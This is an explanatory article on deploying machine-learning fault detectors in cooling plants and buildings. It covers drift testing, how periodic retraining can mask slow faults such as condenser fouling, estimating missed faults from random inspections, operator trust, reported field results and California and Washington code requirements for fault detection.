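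Conventional safety devices have to stay in service after a detector is installed. In a refrigeration plant, these include the high-pressure switch that stops the compressor, low-pressure and freeze protection, motor-overload protection, refrigerant gas detectors in the machinery room, and an independent temperature alarm in each cold store. Their limits do not depend on training data, and the protective switches act quickly. A detector that scores ten-minute windows and waits for an alarm to persist is too slow to replace them, and it should not be able to silence or delay them. The operator also needs a simple alarm for lost data, because a detector that receives no readings raises no alarms and so looks the same as one monitoring a healthy plant.

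### What changes after training

| Change | Example | Likely effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Season | First summer after installation in autumn | False alarms on hot days |
| Setpoint | Chilled water at 9 °C instead of 7 °C | Lasting residuals, unless the setpoint is an input |
| Repair | Technician cleans a condenser that was dirty throughout training | Alarms on a chiller that now works better |
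| Sensor | New thermometer reads 0.5 °C lower than the old one | Constant offset in one reading, and errors in others predicted from it |
| Control software | Valves and fans follow a new sequence | Many learned relationships change at once |

Conditions outside a detector's training data can cause most of its false alarms. This happened with TAMIS, a detector used in electricity production, according to *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026).

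Building codes can require new control software. According to Energy Code Ace's *2025 Title 24, Part 6*, a guide to changes in California's energy code, new or replaced HVAC systems with programmable digital controllers must generally use certified control logic based on ASHRAE Guideline 36. Replacing an old air handler may therefore introduce a control sequence that is absent from the building's historical data.

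Kadel, Li and Chen (2026), in *INSIGHT-HPC*, studied a supercomputing cluster at Texas Tech University, where one machine's normal intake air temperature changed noticeably after a maintenance period. Their software uses maintenance records to divide the data into regimes, and calculates moving averages and trends only within each regime. Without those records, it treats all the data as one regime. A cooling plant could use the same method if staff logged the date of every repair, sensor replacement, setpoint change and software update.

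### Testing for drift

Drift can mean that the inputs have moved outside the range of the training data, as in a heatwave, or that the relationships between readings have changed. An engineer can test for a change in inputs by comparing recent readings with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses D, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. With n independent readings in each sample, the difference is significant at the 5% level if

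D > 1.36 × √(2/n).

With one-minute readings, n is 43,200 for each 30-day month and the limit is 0.009. A gap of one percentage point would then count as drift, so almost any two months would fail the test. But if each day's readings are equivalent to only about seven independent ones, as in the earlier example, n is 210 and the limit rises to 0.13. The engineer should also compare months with similar weather, or the test will mostly detect seasonal changes.

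Changes in relationships show up in the residuals. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on any single day:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5).

Here zₜ is the day's average residual, measured in standard deviations of the daily averages from healthy operation. The test gives a warning when C exceeds 5. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds about 0.5 a day to C, so the warning comes after about ten days. A three-sigma limit would catch the same shift on only about 2% of days. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, each test gives a false warning about once every two and a half years, so a plant with 34 such tests would get about one a month.

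Neither test distinguishes a fault from a harmless change, but the timing of the change often helps. A jump on the day someone replaced a thermometer probably comes from the thermometer, and a shift at every site on the same day suggests weather or a software update. If one chiller changes slowly and the log shows no cause, the chiller is worth inspecting before anyone retrains the model.

### How retraining can hide a slow fault

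Retraining on recent data removes false alarms after a setpoint change, but it can also remove correct ones. Suppose dirt building up on a condenser raises the condensing temperature by 0.1 °C a week, and the detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 1.5 °C. A detector trained once on healthy data raises the alarm after 15 weeks.

If the operator retrains the model every four weeks on the latest 12 weeks of data, the model learns the average condensing temperature for that period. This average lags the current temperature by six weeks, so the residual is 0.6 °C just after retraining and rises to 1.0 °C just before the next. Because the residual never reaches 1.5 °C, the detector has raised no alarm after a year, even though the condensing temperature is by then 5.2 °C too high.

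Cleaning the training data may not remove faults that develop slowly. Kadel and colleagues remove windows flagged by an outlier detector, then the 1% of windows with the highest reconstruction errors. This works for sudden anomalies, but when a condenser gets dirty slowly, each week looks much like the one before, so these filters may miss it. Their software also ranks each new score against the same machine's recent history, which they say emphasises new deviations over persistent ones. Ranking keeps the number of alarms stable when conditions change, but in a chiller it could let an alarm stop while the fault remained. Later checks in their system, based on physics and on comparisons between machines, might still catch such a fault.

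An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the original model running alongside the retrained one. If their residuals move steadily apart, the retrained model may be learning to treat a fault as normal. Retraining is also safer when it follows a documented change rather than a fixed schedule and uses data from a period when a technician had confirmed the plant's condition. Before installing the new model, the engineer should run it on stored data from confirmed faults and reject it if it misses any the old model caught. A fixed limit on the difference between condensing and outdoor temperature gives further protection, because retraining cannot change it.

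### Turning inspections into labels

Every inspection can add a label to the plant's records if the technician notes what was wrong, how they confirmed it and roughly when it began. TAMIS starts at a new production unit with a general model trained on the company's other data. Experts then examine and label alarms on the same screen, and engineers retrain the model with those labels. This is a practical way to start without local fault records, but if experts mostly see high-scoring readings, their labels will mostly cover those.

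Inspecting only the machines that raise alarms can severely bias estimates of recall. Suppose a fleet produces 50 alarms in 1,000 unit-months (one unit-month is one machine monitored for one month). Technicians inspect all 50 and find 30 real faults, so precision is 60%. If they inspect nothing else, their records contain only the 30 faults that the detector caught, and recall appears to be 100%.

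To estimate how many faults the detector missed, they also inspect a random sample of 50 of the 950 silent unit-months and find two faults. This 4% rate implies about 950 × 0.04 = 38 missed faults.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (all inspected) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No alarm (estimated from 50 checks) | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Recall is therefore about 30 ÷ 68, or 44%. This estimate is very uncertain, because two faults in 50 checks are compatible with a true share of anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The detector could have missed anywhere from about 5 to about 130 faults, which puts recall between 19% and 87%. If the technicians made 200 random checks and found eight faults, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 65%.

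Technicians can check a larger share of some groups than others, provided the estimate weights each group by its size. Suppose 100 of the silent cases scored just below the threshold and 850 scored much lower. Technicians inspect 25 from each group and find four faults in the first and none in the second. Scaling each result to its group's size gives 100 × 4/25 + 850 × 0/25 = 16 missed faults. Pooling the 50 checks would give 950 × 4/50 = 76, which is far too high because half the checks went to the highest-scoring tenth of the cases. The weighted estimate is still uncertain, since finding no faults in 25 low-scoring cases does not rule out dozens among the 850.

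The count also depends on how faults are measured. *Research challenges and directions in HVAC fault prevalence* (Kim, Trenbath and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prevalence, the share of units with a fault at a given time, from incidence, how often new faults occur. Of the 65 sources it identified, 41 had information on how common faults were, but none defined how it had measured this. The worked example measures prevalence, so a refrigerant leak that lasts six months counts as six faulty unit-months.

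Technicians may search harder when they know about an alarm than on a random check, which can bias the results. They should follow the same checklist on both kinds of visit, ideally without knowing which kind they are making. Inspections can also miss intermittent faults, so technicians should record "no fault found" as uncertain when the fault may be intermittent. A model trained only on labels from alarms may get better at recognising false alarms but still miss the faults that never triggered an alarm.

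### Whether staff act on the alarms

Few studies seem to measure how building staff come to trust or ignore a detector. User feedback on TAMIS is relevant, though it comes from electricity production. The main problem before TAMIS was the volume of alarms. TAMIS ranks them, and experts said that a daily list of the most critical deviations helped them decide what to examine first. *From Benchmarks to Production* describes this as a significant reduction in alert fatigue, but the evidence is what users said, not a count of alarms they had previously ignored. Farber and colleagues found backlogs in nuclear monitoring centres, where there were more alarms than the available staff could examine.

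An operator can measure how much staff trust a detector by how they respond to its alarms. The software can record whether someone opened each alarm, how long that took, and whether they gave a reason for dismissing it. A falling response rate could show that staff are losing trust long before an ignored alarm leads to a breakdown. Showing the readings behind each alarm and reporting what earlier inspections found would probably help maintain trust, because staff could then judge the detector by its record at their own plant.

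Trusting the detector too much is another risk. If managers cancel routine inspections because it raises no alarms, nobody will find the faults it misses. Those inspections also supply the labels for periods without alarms, so cancelling them removes the evidence that the detector still works.

### Results from working sites

Compass Datacenters, a data-centre operator, replaced fixed-interval maintenance with maintenance based on sensor data and predictive analytics from Schneider Electric, an equipment supplier. Its *Compass and Schneider Electric Utilize AI to Transform Data Center Maintenance* (2025) reports 40% fewer on-site maintenance interventions and 20% lower operating costs. These figures come from the two companies themselves and are for a service that covers electrical as well as cooling equipment. The companies do not say how many faults the service found or missed. Fewer visits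 save money only if the cancelled ones were unnecessary, which may take years to establish.

Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports results for data-centre energy use, but its AI adjusts the controls and does not look for faults. Equinix says the AI cut energy use at a Frankfurt site by 900 megawatt-hours a year and lowered the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use, to around 1.2. At a Singapore site, annual PUE improved by 10%. Equinix measured these results itself and compares the Frankfurt PUE with an industry average of 1.54. That comparison cannot show how much the AI contributed, because a modern site in a cool climate could be well below the average without it.

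Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the savings reported for AI cooling systems are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites. The best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy. Adaptive controls also make fault detection harder, because they keep changing setpoints that a detector may have learned as fixed.

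The most relevant field test covered 42 working chillers in Taiwan over three years. Y.-T. Chen, Lee and colleagues published the study in 2025, and Resnick summarises it in a trade article, *AI Fault Detection Delivers Real Energy Savings Across 42 Operating Chillers*. The researchers trained a neural network on some of the chillers and adapted it to the others. It reached 93% accuracy on three types of fault: low refrigerant, fouled condenser tubes and inefficient running at part load. The same researchers deployed the system, measured the results and reported energy savings.

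Three years of results from 42 machines are much stronger evidence than another laboratory test. But the 93% accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score the same if 93% of the cases were healthy. Resnick does not report the false-alarm rate or the size of the energy saving, and expects accuracy to vary at other sites until engineers tune the model to the local equipment.

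Kadel and colleagues report a precision of 91% and a recall of 82% over 79 days, but their system detected faults in a data centre's computers, not its chillers. Operators had recorded 29 of the test faults, and the researchers had injected the other 140 (83%), so recall on natural failures could be quite different.

### Why most products used written rules

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Characterization and Survey of Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostics* (2017) examined 14 commercial tools, using brochures, websites, technical papers and interviews with developers. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 14 US tools, apparently this one, as showing that methods based purely on expert knowledge dominated the market and that a few vendors were starting to use data-driven ones. In an Australian survey of five tools, the vendors of two claimed that their tools used machine learning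 but did not fully disclose how.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Bayesian network in building energy systems*, report that over 70% of studies concern data-driven methods, but that industry has been slow to adopt them. They name the need for large amounts of labelled fault data as a major obstacle. Data-driven models can also be hard to interpret, and may not transfer to another building or scale to all of a building's subsystems.

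A detector trained on normal data doesn't need labelled faults for training but shares the other problems. Rules can work from the first day, and a technician can check why one raised an alarm. But Lu and colleagues say rules take a long time to develop and are often inaccurate, partly because they can conflict and sensors can be wrong.

Written rules probably still dominate products for ordinary buildings, but the evidence is getting old. The reviews from 2023 and 2025 describe slow adoption but don't include a new count of products, and vendors now advertise AI far more than they did in 2017. A product sold as AI may use rules for most of its alarms and a learned model for a few, so a new survey would have to check how the software generates its alarms.

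### What building codes require

Some codes require automated fault detection, and the requirements suit written rules because they list specific faults. California's energy code requires it for economisers on air-cooled packaged units with a cooling capacity above 33,000 Btu per hour, about 10 kW. Energy Code Ace's *JA6.3 Economizer Fault Detection and Diagnostics Certification Submittal Requirements* lists five faults that the controller must detect:

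- a failed air-temperature sensor
- an economiser that is off when it should be on
- an economiser that is on when it should be off
- a damper that does not adjust
- too much outdoor air

To certify a product, the supplier tests it with and without imposed faults, such as a damper stuck open or a disconnected sensor, then reports the alarms and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. These tests show that the product can respond to obvious faults, but they do not establish its detection rate or false-alarm rate. The sample procedure disconnects each sensor, so it would not show whether the product detects one that reads 2 °C too high. A product that raises a false alarm every week could easily pass the procedure's fault-free check, which consists mainly of undoing the fault and confirming that the alarm clears.

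California also requires tests of fault detection in installed air handlers and the terminal units they serve. According to the California Energy Commission's *2025 NRCA-MCH-13-A Quick Reference*, a certified technician must perform the tests, which take one to two hours per air handler. The form, the Commission's *AHU & Zone Terminal FDD* (2026), has pass and fail boxes and instructions to bypass any alarm delays, so that faults cause alarms immediately, and to restore the delays afterwards. This saves time, but the test does not cover the settings the building will use. The Commission's *2025 NRCA-MCH-12-A Quick Reference* describes a similar test for packaged cooling units.

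Washington State has a broader rule in the *Fault detection and diagnostics* section of the Washington Administrative Code. It applies to new buildings whose HVAC system serves at least 100,000 square feet (9,290 square metres), except hotels and apartment buildings. The system must sample performance at least every 15 minutes, report faults automatically and recommend repairs in order of priority. The rule sets no minimum for how many faults the system must find or how often its recommendations must be right. A separate section, *Economizer fault detection and diagnostics*, sets accuracy limits for the sensors, including a requirement that temperature readings be accurate to within 2 °F (1.1 °C).

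The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) notes that ASHRAE requirements and the International Energy Conservation Code, a model for many US state codes, have included automated fault detection. For its report on rooftop units, NREL questioned 13 providers and seven building owners and found that installation of fault detection in commercial buildings had only just begun.

Regulators long had no standard test to refer to. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Datasets, Benchmarks, and Testing Frameworks for Automated Fault Detection and Diagnostics (AFDD)* (2017), which describes a Berkeley Lab research project, stated that no methods existed to validate the performance of fault-detection algorithms. Test methods from Berkeley Lab and Purdue have since filled part of that gap. A code could now require suppliers to report detection and false-alarm rates on data they had not seen, if someone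 kept producing new test cases. For a detector that learns from each building's history, the test result would still depend on the training data, so the owner would also need to check the detector on site.
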